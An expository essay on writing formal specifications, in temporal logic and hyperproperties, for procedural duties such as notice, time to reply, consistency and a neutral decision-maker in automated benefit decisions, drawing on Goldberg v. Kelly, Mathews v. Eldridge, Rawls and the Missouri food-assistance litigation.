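# Formal Specification of Procedural Properties in Automated Decision Systems

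## Procedural duties, decision logs and the example used throughout

Welfare offices, tax authorities and immigration services use software to decide individual cases, in part or in full. A decision system consists of such software and any people working around it, and it turns a case record into a decision about someone. Its builders want a specification, which is a statement of what the system must do, precise enough that a person or a program can check whether the system does it. The specification for a lift controller starts from the right output, but for a benefits office, often nobody can define the right output. It takes judgment to decide whether a bad back rules out every kind of work, or whether two people under one roof form one household, and two careful officers may disagree. They would probably still agree that the office should tell the person before deciding, hear the answer,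 leave the decision to someone with no stake in it, treat the case as it treats similar ones, and give reasons. This raises the question of whether we can specify how a decision must be made without being able to specify which decision is right.

An outcome property is a requirement on which decision the system reaches, such as "only eligible people are paid". A procedural property is a requirement on how the system reaches its decision, whatever that decision is, such as "no one's benefit stops before the office has told them why it might". To check the eligibility requirement, one must already know who is eligible, which is the same hard question the system has to answer, while checking the warning requirement takes only a dated record of letters.

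Neither property implies the other. An office can warn a tenant and read her reply carefully but still get her income wrong, and another office can cut off exactly the right people without notifying any of them. Most people would still object to the second office, and *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) likewise argues that accuracy alone cannot make automated administration legitimate. Courts have long drawn the same distinction. According to *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), judges who review official decisions generally ask whether the process met the law's standards and do not reconsider the merits, with exceptions such as discrimination.

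### What the law asks of those who decide

The best-known list of such standards for benefits comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which reviewed New York City's procedure for ending welfare payments. A caseworker who doubted a recipient's eligibility discussed those doubts with the recipient and then recommended termination to a supervisor. If the supervisor agreed, the recipient got a letter with the reasons and had seven days to ask a higher official for a review, for which she could submit a written statement. Payments stopped as soon as that official upheld the decision, and a full hearing was available only afterwards. The Court accepted the letter but rejected the rest of the procedure because recipients could not appear before the deciding official, speak to that official or question the witnesses against them.

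The Court held that before cutting off welfare, an office must give the recipient timely and adequate notice with reasons, and an effective chance to answer in person and confront adverse witnesses. The recipient may bring a lawyer. The decision must rest only on the legal rules and the evidence at the hearing, and the decision-maker should state the reasons and the evidence relied on. The decision-maker must also be impartial. Earlier contact with the case does not always disqualify an official, but taking part in the determination under review does.

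Parts of this list are almost specific enough for a program to check. For example, a program could compare two names to see whether the official who reviewed a termination also proposed it. But the list also contains the words "adequate" and "effective", and the Court added that a hearing must suit the capacities and circumstances of the people it is for. The Court also left the number of days somewhat open. It did not consider seven days too short in itself, but said that fairness might sometimes require more.

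*Goldberg* does not include a duty of like treatment. That duty comes from an older idea of formal justice, that "like cases should be treated alike", which Eliot (2020), in *An Impact Model of AI on the Principles of Justice*, takes from the legal scholar Richard Susskind. Susskind lists it alongside natural justice, which requires that each side can state its case and that nobody judges their own. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* describes an administrative law with no general obligation to give reasons, so that duty is not universal either. Notice, a hearing, a neutral decision-maker, like treatment and reasons are therefore a fair working list of duties, but a legal system need not impose all five in every case.

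How much they demand also varies within one system. Six years after *Goldberg* the same court decided *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the full text of which is in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976). George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits and argued that he, too, should have had a hearing first. The Court said no, and set out three factors for deciding how much procedure is due:

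- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure will take the benefit away wrongly, and how much an extra safeguard would probably reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including the money and staff time that the safeguard would cost

The Court reasoned that disability benefits do not depend on poverty, so wrongly stopping them would usually do less harm than in the welfare case. The decisions relied mostly on doctors' reports, which a hearing would do little to improve. Recipients could already see their file, read the agency's tentative view and answer it in writing. The Court concluded that these considerations outweighed a wait of more than a year between the last payment and a decision after a hearing.

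The Court attached no units or weights to the three factors, although they look like an inequality. Justice Hugo Black had anticipated this difficulty in his *Goldberg* dissent, where he complained that nothing in the majority's weighing indicated what tomorrow's balance would be. Somebody therefore has to settle which duties apply, and how strictly, before they can be formalised in a specification.

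In *Mathews*, the Court also warned against judging a procedure by its outcomes. Critics of the disability programme pointed to how often its decisions were reversed on appeal. The reversal rate was 58.6% for reconsidered decisions that people appealed, but 3.3% overall. The Court thought such figures relevant but not controlling. Claimants could add new evidence at any stage, so a reversal might mean only that the file had changed since the first decision.

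### A housing-benefit office and its log

Suppose a city agency pays housing benefit to tenants on low incomes. Each month its software compares the income that a tenant declared with payroll records. If the payroll figure is over the limit, the software proposes to stop the benefit, and a case begins. Five events matter:

- Notice: the agency writes to the tenant that it may stop the benefit, gives the ground and invites a reply within 14 days.
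- Disclosure: the agency sends the payroll record on which it relies.
- Submission: the tenant's reply arrives, with any documents.
- Decision: the agency continues or stops the benefit.
- Reasons: the agency sends its explanation.

The software writes each event to a log, with the date and the name of the officer or program responsible. It makes one further entry, "opened", when an officer or the program that drafts decisions opens a submission. (A court following *Goldberg* would probably want an oral hearing for a benefit of this kind. Written replies keep the example small.)

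| Event | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | day 0 | day 0 | day 0 |
| Disclosure | day 1 | day 1 | day 1 |
| Submission | day 9 | none | day 9 |
| Opened | day 10 | none | never |
| Decision | day 15: continue | day 8: stop | day 15: stop |
| Reasons | day 15 | day 8 | day 15 |

Case A is procedurally in order. The tenant sent payslips showing that the job had ended, an officer opened them, and the agency decided after the 14 days were over. The procedure would have been equally in order if the agency had stopped the benefit. In Case B the agency stopped the benefit on day 8, with six days of the reply period left. The tenant then had a letter saying the matter was closed and sent nothing, so the log does not show what she would have sent. Case C, in which the benefit also stopped, differs procedurally from Case A only in that nobody opened the tenant's submission. The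 complaint about the procedure in Cases B and C does not depend on whether stopping the benefit was the right decision, which it may still have been and which cannot be determined from the log.

A check of the log is limited by what the log records. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) studies a real failure of this kind, the American case *Holmes v. Knodell*. Missouri required everyone who applied for food benefits to phone in for an interview. Some called ten or twenty times without getting through. Nearly half of all denials were for reasons unrelated to eligibility, such as a missed interview, and the judge found a violation of due process. A case log with entries for "interview letter sent", "no interview" and "denied" would show nothing wrong for applicants who were denied because they couldn't get through, since the evidence of their failed calls was in the telephone system.

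### Statements about one case

A trace is the time-ordered record of events in one run of a system, here one case. To apply logic to a trace, we treat each day as a step and label it with the set of that day's events. Case A becomes notice on day 0, disclosure on day 1, nothing until the submission on day 9, and so on up to day 15, which has both a decision and reasons. The usual theory assumes that traces never end. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) extend finite runs by repeating the last state forever. A closed case file can similarly be extended with an endless series of empty days.

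Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about the order of events. To the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" (written →) it adds operators, three of which go a long way:

- *always* p: p holds today and on every later day
- *eventually* p: p holds today or on some later day
- *once before* p: p held on some earlier day

With these, the duty to warn people first becomes one line:

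> always (decision → once before notice)

The condition requires that if the agency decides a case on some day, it gave notice on an earlier day. In Case A, the agency makes a decision only on day 15, so the condition holds trivially on every other day. It holds on day 15 because the agency gave notice on day 0. Cases B and C have other faults, but they also satisfy the condition because both tenants received notice before the decision. Any of the three cases would fail if its notice were removed.

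*Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) defines the operator "once" to include the present moment, whereas the past operator in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* covers only strictly earlier moments. If the agency sends a notice and stops the benefit on the same day, it complies with the rule under the inclusive definition but breaks it under the strict one. "Once before" has the strict meaning, which is surely what a duty to warn people requires.

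"Eventually" needs similar care. The statement

> always (submission → eventually opened)

is false of Case C, as it should be. It is true of Case B only because there was no submission to open. But it would also become true of Case C if an officer opened the envelope on day 40, long after the benefit had stopped, because "eventually" carries no deadline. And while a case is still running, nobody can say that an "eventually" has failed; the event may yet come.

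A specification in this language is a set of such statements, and a system satisfies the specification when every trace it can produce satisfies every statement in it. Last year's log may not contain all of those traces, so the system can violate the specification even if every trace in the log satisfies it. What evidence settles each kind of property is therefore a separate question.

### What the person affected can know

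Some duties concern what the tenant is in a position to know. To express them, logicians add an operator, "agent *a* knows that p". This statement is true at a given point if p is true in every possible case that *a* cannot tell apart from the actual one up to that point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) explains the idea with Zoe, who can hear her yard but not see it. The hen always clucks and the dog never barks. Zoe knows that there is a hen, but she doesn't know whether there is a dog, because the yard would sound the same without one.

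The tenant in Case C is in Zoe's position. She sees the notice, the payroll record, her own submission, the decision and the reasons, but "opened" entries are not visible to her. If an officer had read her submission and stopped the benefit anyway, with the same standard letter, she would have seen exactly the same things. She would not know in either case whether anyone had read her submission.

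Finkbeiner and Siber use a toy hiring system to show how much can depend on this. In each round, a recruiter picks a preferred job and gender while the applicant simultaneously chooses what to apply with, and the applicant gets an offer if the two match. In one version the applicant sees the recruiter's preference afterwards, and in the other it stays hidden. Both versions produce exactly the same rounds and offers, but a rejected applicant knows what would have brought an offer only in the version that reveals the preference.

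The knowledge operator covers everything that follows from what a person has observed, whether or not she could work it out. A tenant who cannot read the language of the notice still "knows" the ground it gives, in the formal sense. The Supreme Court's remark about capacities and circumstances was aimed at such people, but the operator does not account for their difficulty in understanding the notice.

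### Statements about several cases

Case D has a log that matches Case A's entry for entry: the same payroll figure, the same kind of payslips on day 9, an officer opening them on day 10, and a decision with reasons on day 15. In Case D, the agency stops the benefit. Something has gone wrong, but neither file contains a flaw that a procedural rule could detect.

No rule about single traces can detect inconsistency between cases without also rejecting some consistent agencies. An agency that had handled only Case A would be consistent, and so would one that had handled only Case D, so a rule that never rejects a consistent agency must accept both traces. Because the rule applies to each trace separately, it must also accept an agency that produced both, even though that agency is inconsistent. By contrast, a single trace with a decision and no earlier notice proves a violation, whatever the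 other traces contain.

Clarkson and Schneider call requirements like consistency hyperproperties. A trace property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system has the property if all its traces belong to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable *sets* of traces, so whether one trace is acceptable can depend on which others the system produces. In their plainest example, requiring the average response time to be under a second in each run is a trace property, but requiring it over all runs together is a hyperproperty, because one slow run may be acceptable if the rest are quick. Whether an agent knows something also depends on comparing traces, specifically those the agent cannot tell apart.

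For consistency there is a model in computer security, where a system should appear deterministic to users without clearance for its secrets. The formula that Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, gives for this comes, in words, to:

> for all traces x and y: if x and y have the same public input, then always (x and y have the same visible output)

Unlike the rule about notice, this formula begins with "for all traces x and y", which lets it refer to two cases at once. If we replace the public input with the facts of the case and the visible output with the decision, Cases A and D together violate the formula.

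The tenant in Case D cannot run this check because she has only her own file, which is in order. The agency has both files, and *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that systems trained on an agency's past determinations could find such inconsistencies for it. Older procedural safeguards mostly work through individual hearings, and *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) argued that automation devalues these hearings.

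## When to specify the procedure instead of the outcome

If the housing office could write down which decision is right and check each decision against that, doing so would be better than having a rule about warning letters. Whether it should use such a rule instead depends on how the procedure relates to the right decision. In the standard account of that relation, which comes from political philosophy, Rawls (1999) distinguishes perfect, imperfect and pure procedural justice by whether a standard for the right result exists apart from the procedure, and whether any procedure is sure to meet it (*A Theory of Justice*).

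### A cake, a trial and a bet

Several people want to divide a cake and agree that equal shares are fair. One of them cuts it and takes the last piece, so the cutter gets the most cake by cutting equally. This is perfect procedural justice, in which the standard for a fair result is set before the procedure and the procedure guarantees that result, provided that the cutter can cut evenly and wants as much cake as possible. A specifier should write an outcome property here, because anyone can check the result by weighing the slices. Calculating a monthly benefit from an agreed income and a published formula is a task of this kind, and a program can check every payment against the formula. Rawls thought such cases were rare, if not impossible, in matters of much practical interest. In a benefits office, they include little more than the arithmetic left after someone has settled the facts.

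A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. The right result is clear (convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence), but no rules of evidence always lead to it, so a court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent man. In such cases, a specifier needs both procedural and outcome properties. A program can check the procedural property on the day of the decision. The outcome property can only be checked later, but it states the procedure's purpose and so provides a standard for comparing procedures. For example, much of the case for an agency giving tenants 14 days to reply instead of seven is that the longer period prevents more mistaken terminations. Because a trace can satisfy the procedural property and still end in a wrong decision, the specification should also provide a way to reopen a case.

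Rawls's example of pure procedural justice is gambling. If people make a series of fair bets, the final distribution of money is fair, or at least not unfair, whatever it is. No standard independent of the betting determines a correct distribution. Similarly, if the housing agency has ten flats and a hundred equally entitled families, and draws lots, the procedural specification is complete because no allocation is correct independently of the draw.

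According to Rawls, a fair procedure makes the result fair only if someone actually carries it out. A clerk who gives the flats to ten friends produces a list that the lottery could have produced, so nobody can expose the clerk by inspecting the list. The agency therefore needs a trustworthy record of the draw. The starting conditions matter too. Rawls assumes that the players bet voluntarily, that nobody cheats, that no bet favours either side and that the background is fair. If half the eligible families never heard about the flats, a perfectly random draw among the rest would be unfair to the families who were left out, even though the log would show no fault in the draw.

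Rawls wanted to treat the distribution of a society's income and wealth as a matter of pure procedural justice, given just background institutions. He saw a practical advantage in not having to track everyone's changing circumstances or judge each transaction separately. Software builders are drawn to procedural specifications for much the same reason. But Rawls also pointed out that utilitarians do have an independent standard for judging distributions, the greatest total satisfaction, and would therefore regard the same institutions as imperfect procedural justice. People can thus disagree about whether a problem has an independent standard for outcomes before they disagree about any particular outcome.

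### Benefit, credit and sentencing decisions

A specifier can be unable to define or check the right outcome for three different reasons. There may be no standard apart from the procedure, there may be no way to observe in time whether the decision meets the standard, or people may disagree about the standard. Real decisions mix these reasons, but distinguishing them is useful because they call for different remedies.

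Deciding whether to stop a housing benefit is mostly a problem of observation. The law sets an income limit and the tenant's income is a fact, but the office sees only a payroll record, which may be out of date or belong to someone with the same name. Better data, such as the payslips in Case A, would reduce this problem, and a hearing is one way to get it. Deciding whether two people under one roof form one household is a different problem, because two officers with the same complete file may still disagree, and no further document would help. The legislature could define a household as everyone who shares a kitchen, which a program could check, but many people would think this the wrong test for student flats.

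A lender wants to lend to people who will repay. That standard is fairly clear, but the lender must decide before it can observe repayment. It can later count the loans that went bad, but it never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid, so a test on past loans covers only the kind of people whom earlier rules approved. People also disagree somewhat about the standard itself. Even if an applicant's postcode predicts default, many people would say a lender may not hold it against her.

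In sentencing, disagreement is the main obstacle to specifying the outcome. Rawls uses guilt as an example of a fact that a court may get wrong, but after the conviction the judge may know everything relevant about the burglary and still face a dispute about what the sentence is for. A term that matches the gravity of the offence might differ from one that prevents further burglaries. A program that predicts reoffending helps only with prevention, so an agency that adopted its accuracy as the outcome property would settle the dispute in favour of prevention without anyone having argued for it.

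Decisions with no standard outside the procedure seem rarer, though some legal theorists would put every hard legal case in this group. The clearest example is a lottery among equals.

### Whether a hard case has an answer before the hearing

In the early 1990s, Hage, Leenes and Lodder argued against the usual design of legal expert systems, which derive a conclusion from the facts and the legal rules. In such a system, whether the conclusion is true depends only on the premises, regardless of who argued what. Hage, Leenes and Lodder held that the truth of a legal conclusion depends on the reasoning that led to it. In critical cases, they argued, that reasoning is a contest between parties, and the course of the argument determines whether the conclusion is true.

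The household question shows why this view is attractive. Someone has to decide what "household" covers before anyone can derive a conclusion from the rule, and the tenant and the agency disagree about what it covers. The premise they end up with depends on what each side claims, concedes and rebuts. On this view, hard cases would be close to what Rawls calls pure procedural justice.

Hage, Leenes and Lodder also built a formal framework for modelling such disputes and tried it on an actual Dutch case, which showed both its possibilities and its shortcomings. They found that no single set of rational dialogue rules exists, since different types of dialogue have different rules, and that the rules of legal procedure are as much part of the law as the rules about who is entitled to what. Their framework therefore lets the user supply the dialogue rules.

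The other start of this line of work has the rules filled in. Gordon (1993), in *The Pleadings Game*, modelled pleading, the stage of a civil lawsuit in which the parties work out what they disagree about, as a game for two players. The program keeps a record of each side's open, conceded and denied statements. Players may concede or deny a statement, defend a claim with an argument, or declare a rule. They must answer every relevant open statement, they get one answer to each, and they may not retract a claim. The moves have to respect norms such as these:

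- No party may contradict himself.
- A party who concedes that a rule is valid must accept it for everything that meets its conditions.
- A party may support a claim with an argument only if the other side has denied the claim and it is still at issue.

In Gordon's example, Smith and Jones have both lent Miller money for an oil tanker, which secures both loans. Miller defaults, and the lenders dispute who gets paid first. Smith argues that his claim on the ship is effective because he possesses it, which is enough for "goods" under the commercial code. Jones denies that Smith possesses it, questions whether a ship is "goods", and adds that a shipping statute requires a filed document. Smith answers that the code is newer than the statute. Jones replies that federal law outranks state law, and Smith concedes this. When no relevant statement is left to answer, the program lists six open issues,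 including whether Smith has possession and whether each of two formal rules represents the law correctly. The game ends in a draw, and the case goes to trial. If no issue had remained, the program could have named a winner from the record.

A program can enforce these norms without determining who should be paid, which is the purpose of a procedural specification. But Gordon's rules enforce only a weaker version of the norm against contradiction. In full first-order logic, a program that searches for a contradiction may run forever if there is none, so the rules use a weaker kind of inference that a program can always finish. A party can therefore satisfy the rule while making contradictory claims, if the contradiction appears only after a long chain of reasoning.

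Gordon thought that good proceedings could still reach a wrong conclusion. He wrote that fair norms of discussion can achieve only imperfect procedural justice, and he kept a human judge for the open issues. (Henry Prakken later modelled adjudication itself, with the judge as a participant in the dialogue.) So two formal models of legal dialogue from the same years rest on opposite answers to whether a conclusion can be wrong when the procedure was followed correctly.

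For routine cases, Gordon's answer is surely the better one. Suppose the income limit is 2,000 a month, the tenant earns 2,400, and she agrees with both figures. If the office notifies her, hears her and then continues the benefit, its decision is wrong despite the hearing. This weakens the argument of Hage, Leenes and Lodder only to a limited extent, because it rests on hard cases. Moreover, an office cannot always tell in advance which cases are routine. Case A looked routine until the payslips arrived on day 9. The Pleadings Game suggests a sensible criterion. A case is routine if no issue remains after both sides have had their turn. By that criterion, even routine cases need some procedure to establish that they are routine.

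The argument also has trouble with hard cases. Lawyers often say that a court followed every rule of procedure but got the law wrong, and higher courts reverse decisions on that ground. If the proceedings had made the conclusion true, there would be no error to reverse. One could reply that the appeal is part of the proceedings, so no conclusion is true until the last court has ruled. But then the last court could never be wrong, and a judge who dissented from its ruling would be mistaken by definition, which is hard to believe. These objections don't rule out the weaker claim that in a hard case nobody can identify the right answer before the proceedings, whether or not there is one.

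The weaker claim is enough to justify a procedural specification. The stronger claim, that the proceedings themselves make an answer right, would matter later, when the agency reviews its work. Suppose two panels decide the same 200 household cases, both follow the procedure correctly, and they disagree on 30. If each case has a right answer independent of the proceedings, one panel was wrong in each of those 30 cases, so at least 30 of the 400 decisions were errors. If the proceedings make the answer right, the agency has found an inconsistency but no errors. An agency that is unsure which view is correct has good reason to keep running such comparisons.

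### Choosing a procedure means choosing values

A more practical objection to specifying procedures is that people do it because they cannot agree on outcomes, but they may then have the same disagreement over which procedure to choose. Say that a tenant's employer has gone bankrupt and she cannot get a document to show that her job ended. On the same evidence, her benefit stops if she must prove that the job ended, but continues if the agency must prove that she still has the income. Which rule people prefer will probably depend on whether they worry more about wrongful payments or wrongful terminations. Hage, Leenes and Lodder found no uniquely rational set of dialogue rules, so we are unlikely to settle this choice by reason alone. Gordon's limit of one answer per statement guarantees that the game ends, but it also favors a party with a lawyer over a tenant who writes her own letters.

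Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, proved a version of this conflict. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a program repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and learns from the rewards. In the multi-agent version each pick gives a reward to everyone, though not necessarily the same one. A policy is a list of probabilities, with p(k) as the chance of picking arm k. Caiata and colleagues call a policy for N people procedurally fair if it is possible to divide its probability into personal shares y(i,k), for person i and arm k, such that:

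> for every person i: the shares y(i,k) add up to 1/N, and y(i,k) = 0 unless k is one of i's favourite arms
>
> for every arm k: the shares y(i,k) of all the people add up to p(k)

Each person controls an equal share of the probability and assigns it to the option they like best. The paper's small numerical example can be illustrated with a landlord who can pay to repair either the lift or the roof. Two tenants gain 1 from the lift repair and nothing from the roof repair, and the reverse is true for the third.

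| Aim of the policy | Chance of lift repair | Expected gain of each tenant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal say | 2/3 | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 | 5/3 |
| Equal gains | 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Greatest total | 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 |

Each tenant has a single favourite, so only one policy gives them an equal say, and that policy neither equalises the gains nor maximises the total. The proofs construct such examples for any group of two or more people. They show that the aims can conflict, but not that they always do. If all three tenants preferred the lift, repairing it every time would give them an equal say and the greatest total.

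The result also depends on how the definition treats a say: it counts only first choices, and nobody can transfer a share to a compromise. Suppose three tenants each want a different repair, worth 1 to the one who wants it and 0 to the others, while a fourth repair is worth 0.9 to each of them. A procedurally fair policy never picks the fourth. Each tenant's expected value is then 1/3 instead of 0.9, and all three would vote to abolish the procedure. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses for the sake of representation. It is doubtful, however, that most people who ask for a say mean one they cannot use to reach a compromise.

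Another difficulty is that the definition requires only that a suitable division into shares exists. A landlord who consulted no one and happened to set the odds at 2/3 and 1/3 would pass. Caiata and colleagues cite pure procedural justice as their inspiration, but Rawls warned that a result is not fair just because a fair procedure could have produced it. The formula describes the odds that an equal say would produce, so someone would still have to check that the tenants had an equal say.

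Giving people an equal say can conflict with maximising the total reward, but choosing the fair procedure may often reduce that total only slightly. In 7,776 artificial cases with fixed and known average rewards, the procedurally fair policies of Caiata and colleagues achieved 97% of the greatest possible total on average. They also scored 0.98 out of 1 for equality, but this is weak evidence, because a policy that simply maximised the total scored 0.97. The equal-say policy in the lift example would also score about 0.93, even though the third tenant gets half as much as the neighbours. In a test that used the rankings of 50 real voters, the equal-say policy reached 90% of the greatest total, while the policy with the greatest total scored only 0.38 out of 1 for equal say.

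Caiata and colleagues conclude that every choice of a fairness criterion is a value judgment, which seems right. The same applies to accounts of AI alignment that rely on a fair process. Procedural specifications are still useful, because people who would never agree on whether a particular tenant should keep her benefit may well agree on who has to prove what, especially if they settle it before they know whose case comes next. They also have to settle it only once, in public, for thousands of cases. The main danger is that nobody notices the choice. A programmer who writes "if no reply, stop the benefit" has assigned the burden of proof, probably without thinking of it as a policy.

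### A decision test

A specifier can ask these questions separately for each part of a decision, since the answers may differ for the arithmetic, the facts and the contested words in a single case.

1. Could two competent people, with the information available on the day, check the decision against a written rule and agree? If so, specify the outcome. Add the procedural duties that the law imposes anyway, and those needed to make sure that the information is right.
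2. Would they agree if they knew more? Then specify the procedure, and choose steps that bring the missing information in. Measure the outcomes wherever the truth comes out later, and revise the procedure if it does badly.
3. Would they disagree even with all the facts? Ask whether somebody, such as a legislature, has the authority to settle the standard. If that body settles it, go back to question 1. If it can't or won't, specify the procedure and get its approval for the parts that favour one side, above all the burden of proof.
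4. Is there nothing to be right or wrong about except whether the procedure was fair? Then specify all of it, including who gets to take part, and keep a record which proves that it took place.
5. Before adopting any procedure, run some disputed cases through it and through a plausible rival. If the results differ, someone who answers to the public should make the choice between them.

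## Specifying notice, deadlines and a neutral decision-maker

Suppose the housing agency's rulebook says "no termination without notice and time to reply". Somebody has to turn this rule into a formula before a program can check it.

### From the sentence to a formula

Call a decision to stop the benefit "stop" and the tenant's submission "reply". The earlier formula for the duty to warn people leaves out the time to reply, so the agency could send notice on Monday and stop the benefit on Tuesday. The tenant has had her chance once she has replied or the reply period has run out, and notice must have come before either:

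> always (stop → once before ((reply or period over) and once before notice))

The nesting fixes the order of events, so a letter the tenant sent before the notice does not count as a reply to it.

The log has no entry for "period over", so a program must work it out from the date of the notice. For this we can add the operator *at least n days ago* p, which is true if p held n or more days before today. (It is only a shorthand, since each step of the trace is a day and one could write "yesterday" n times.) The rule becomes:

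> always (stop → (once before (reply and once before notice)) or (at least 15 days ago notice))

The number is 15 because the tenant has 14 days to reply. If notice goes out on day 0, she may still reply on day 14, so the agency may not act on her failure to reply until day 15. If a programmer writes 14 instead, the agency could act a day early, while she still has time to reply.

| Case | Stop | Earlier reply | Days since notice | Formula |
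|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | never | day 9 | – | true |
| B | day 8 | none | 8 | false |
| C | day 15 | day 9 | 15 | true |

Case C satisfies the formula even though nobody opened the tenant's submission, because the formula requires only that the tenant have a chance to reply. Whether a reply can affect the decision is a separate property.

Writing the formula also forced several choices that the sentence in the rulebook had left open:

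- When does notice count as given? The log records the day the agency wrote. If the post takes four days, the tenant has ten days left to reply.
- Does any reply end the period? Suppose the tenant in Case B had written on day 3, "payslips to follow". The formula would then allow the agency to stop her benefit on day 8. The agency could instead wait for a reply that she marks as complete, or always wait the full period.
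- Does late disclosure restart the clock? She cannot answer a payroll record that she has not seen.
- Are these calendar days or working days, and does a reply count when she posts it or when it arrives?

Each answer changes the formula only slightly but greatly affects some tenants' cases. Even with every question settled, an agency can comply in form only, for example by giving notice about undeclared income and then stopping the benefit because of a lodger. Requiring the decision to rest on the ground given in the notice would prevent this, but no formula of this kind can determine whether the letter explained that ground well enough for the tenant to answer it, which the Supreme Court in *Goldberg* called "adequate" notice.

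### Why "eventually" is too weak

Other duties require the agency to act after the tenant does. If she asks for an interview, the agency should give her one:

> always (request → eventually interview)

Even if she is still waiting on day 400, this "eventually" has not failed, because, as *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) points out, every finite record of such a system can continue with the awaited response. Closing the file would settle the matter, but the agency controls when that happens. Adding a time limit solves the problem:

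> always (request → within 30 days interview)

With a 30-day deadline, a request that is still unanswered after 30 days proves a violation. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* shows that no finite record can prove a violation of a limit on the long-run average response time, because later responses can always bring the average down. An average over a particular month, however, can be checked once the month has ended.

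### The telephone queue in Missouri

The time limit in Missouri's food-assistance programme applied to the applicant rather than the agency. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri's *Order* (2024) in *Holmes v. Knodell*, the agency sent a letter telling the applicant to phone for an interview within five days, then a second notice giving a final deadline of 30 days after the application. If no interview had taken place by then, the software denied the application, even if the applicant had tried to get one. Such a denial would have satisfied a rule that required notice and 30 days beforehand.

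Mary Holmes, who had throat cancer, joined the queue on 13 January 2022 behind 472 people and waited two hours without reaching anyone. The next day she joined behind 692 people and waited an hour and 37 minutes. The agency denied her application in February. The court called it arbitrary to deny every such application on day 30 regardless of the applicant's attempts to get through.

A year later the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri's *Order* (2025) turned the missing duty into numbers. Ninety percent of callers were to wait no more than 20 minutes, and the agency was to reject no more than 20% of all applications for want of an interview. The order also barred the agency from rejecting anyone on that ground who had made "reasonable attempts" to get one, and defined these by events that a program can count:

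- more than one call to the interview line that the system turned away
- two calls with more than 15 minutes on hold each time
- a logged visit to an office
- an interview appointment

If "attempt" means that the applicant has met any of these conditions, the rule is:

> always (denial for no interview → not (once before attempt))

To check this, a program must join the telephone records to the case files, which seems feasible because callers to the interview line identified themselves by case number or Social Security number. The rule would have protected Holmes several times over. But it would not have counted her call of 28 January, when she gave up after 14 minutes and 12 seconds, and someone who gave up that soon every day for a month would have no protection. We can tell that this result would be wrong because "reasonable" still has a meaning outside the definition.

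Both general targets have weaknesses. An agency can shorten the queue by turning away more callers, and in March 2025 the interview line turned away 50,488 calls while average waits were close to 50 minutes. The limit on rejections makes this tactic less useful, since people who cannot get through do not get interviewed. But the effect of that limit depends on whether it is a share of applications or of denials, and the 2024 order seems to give the same figure, about half, for both. If an office approves 60 of 100 applications, rejects 20 for want of an interview and rejects 20 for other reasons, the share is 20% of applications but 50% of denials.

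None of these numbers binds Missouri now. In August 2026, the federal appeals court upheld the finding that the agency had denied Holmes and another applicant, Denise Davis, due process (Shepherd, 2026). But it vacated the order because the lower court had not asked whether an ordinary legal remedy would be enough and had imposed changes for every applicant in the state. It also held that applicants could not sue under the statute that requires "timely, accurate, and fair service".

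The constitutional duty in the previous case was enforceable despite being vague. Alaskans relied on a more exact rule, a federal deadline of seven to 30 days for processing SNAP applications, but KYUK's *Federal judge sides with state in Alaskans’ lawsuit over SNAP delays* (2026) reports that a judge ruled in May that applicants could not sue to enforce it. The state was then processing 29% of applications on time, and the average took 47 days. A precise time limit makes a violation easy to prove, but the proof is of little use to an applicant who has no right to act on it.

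### Can the office meet the deadline?

Whoever writes a time limit should also check that the office has the capacity to meet it. Daw and colleagues built their queueing model of the Missouri call centres for questions of this kind. The standard staffing model, called Erlang-A, assumes that callers who hang up are gone for good, so hang-ups relieve the queue. People who need food tend to call again. The new model therefore sends many of them back into the queue hours or days later. It also brings back callers whose interview left something unfinished, and those who succeeded but must renew their benefit after six months. For an overloaded centre that has settled into a steady state, the equations give:

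> people who give up for good each day = new callers each day − (successful calls each day × share of enrolled people who leave the programme instead of renewing)

Suppose 100 new people call each day, staff complete 80 successful interviews a day, and three in four enrolled people come back to renew. Then 60 people return each day, so 160 people need one of 80 interviews, and 80 of them give up. If callers were more patient, the queue would be longer, but just as many would give up.

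Daw and colleagues fitted the model to records from four call centres. One had 52 staff and about 2,930 calls a day, only about 620 of them from new callers by the model's estimate. Bringing the average wait there below a minute would take 125 staff under Erlang-A and 194 under the new model. At another centre, 58 staff would be enough under either model. The records do not show who redialled, so the fit relies on a range of assumed behaviour, and the fitted time to answer at the 52-staff centre still differed by 27 minutes from the observed 118. I trust the direction of the results more than the staffing numbers.

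The agency had estimated that it needed at least 150 more staff to get waits below two minutes. According to the model, it could reach that target with no new staff by cutting call length by 75%, or by asking people to renew once a year instead of every six months. With 50 more staff, halving call length would be enough. However, the model cannot predict whether a particular caller would get through within 30 days, and a formula about a single case depends on that.

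### A neutral decision-maker

Agencies can turn neutrality into a rule about names, under which whoever investigated a case may not decide it:

> for every officer o: always (o decides → not (o investigates or once before (o investigates)))

The formula includes "o investigates" twice because "once before" covers only earlier days. Without the first occurrence, the rule would allow an officer to investigate in the morning and decide that afternoon. The strict meaning of "once before" protected the tenant in the notice rule, but it would create a loophole in a prohibition.

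The housing log records which officer or program is behind each event, but someone must define which events count as investigating. If opening the tenant's submission counts, the officer who read the payslips in Case A cannot decide the case, which defeats the purpose of sending them. It makes more sense to count only the comparison with payroll records and the proposal to stop the benefit. A program does both in the housing office, so the rule must cover programs as well as people and bar that program from also issuing the decision.

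The agency could get around the rule that the investigator and decision-maker must be different by splitting the program into two modules with different names and the same data. Or an officer could sign whatever the investigator drafted. In each case, a monitor would detect two names and allow the decision. The monitor could apply the same rule to AI agents.

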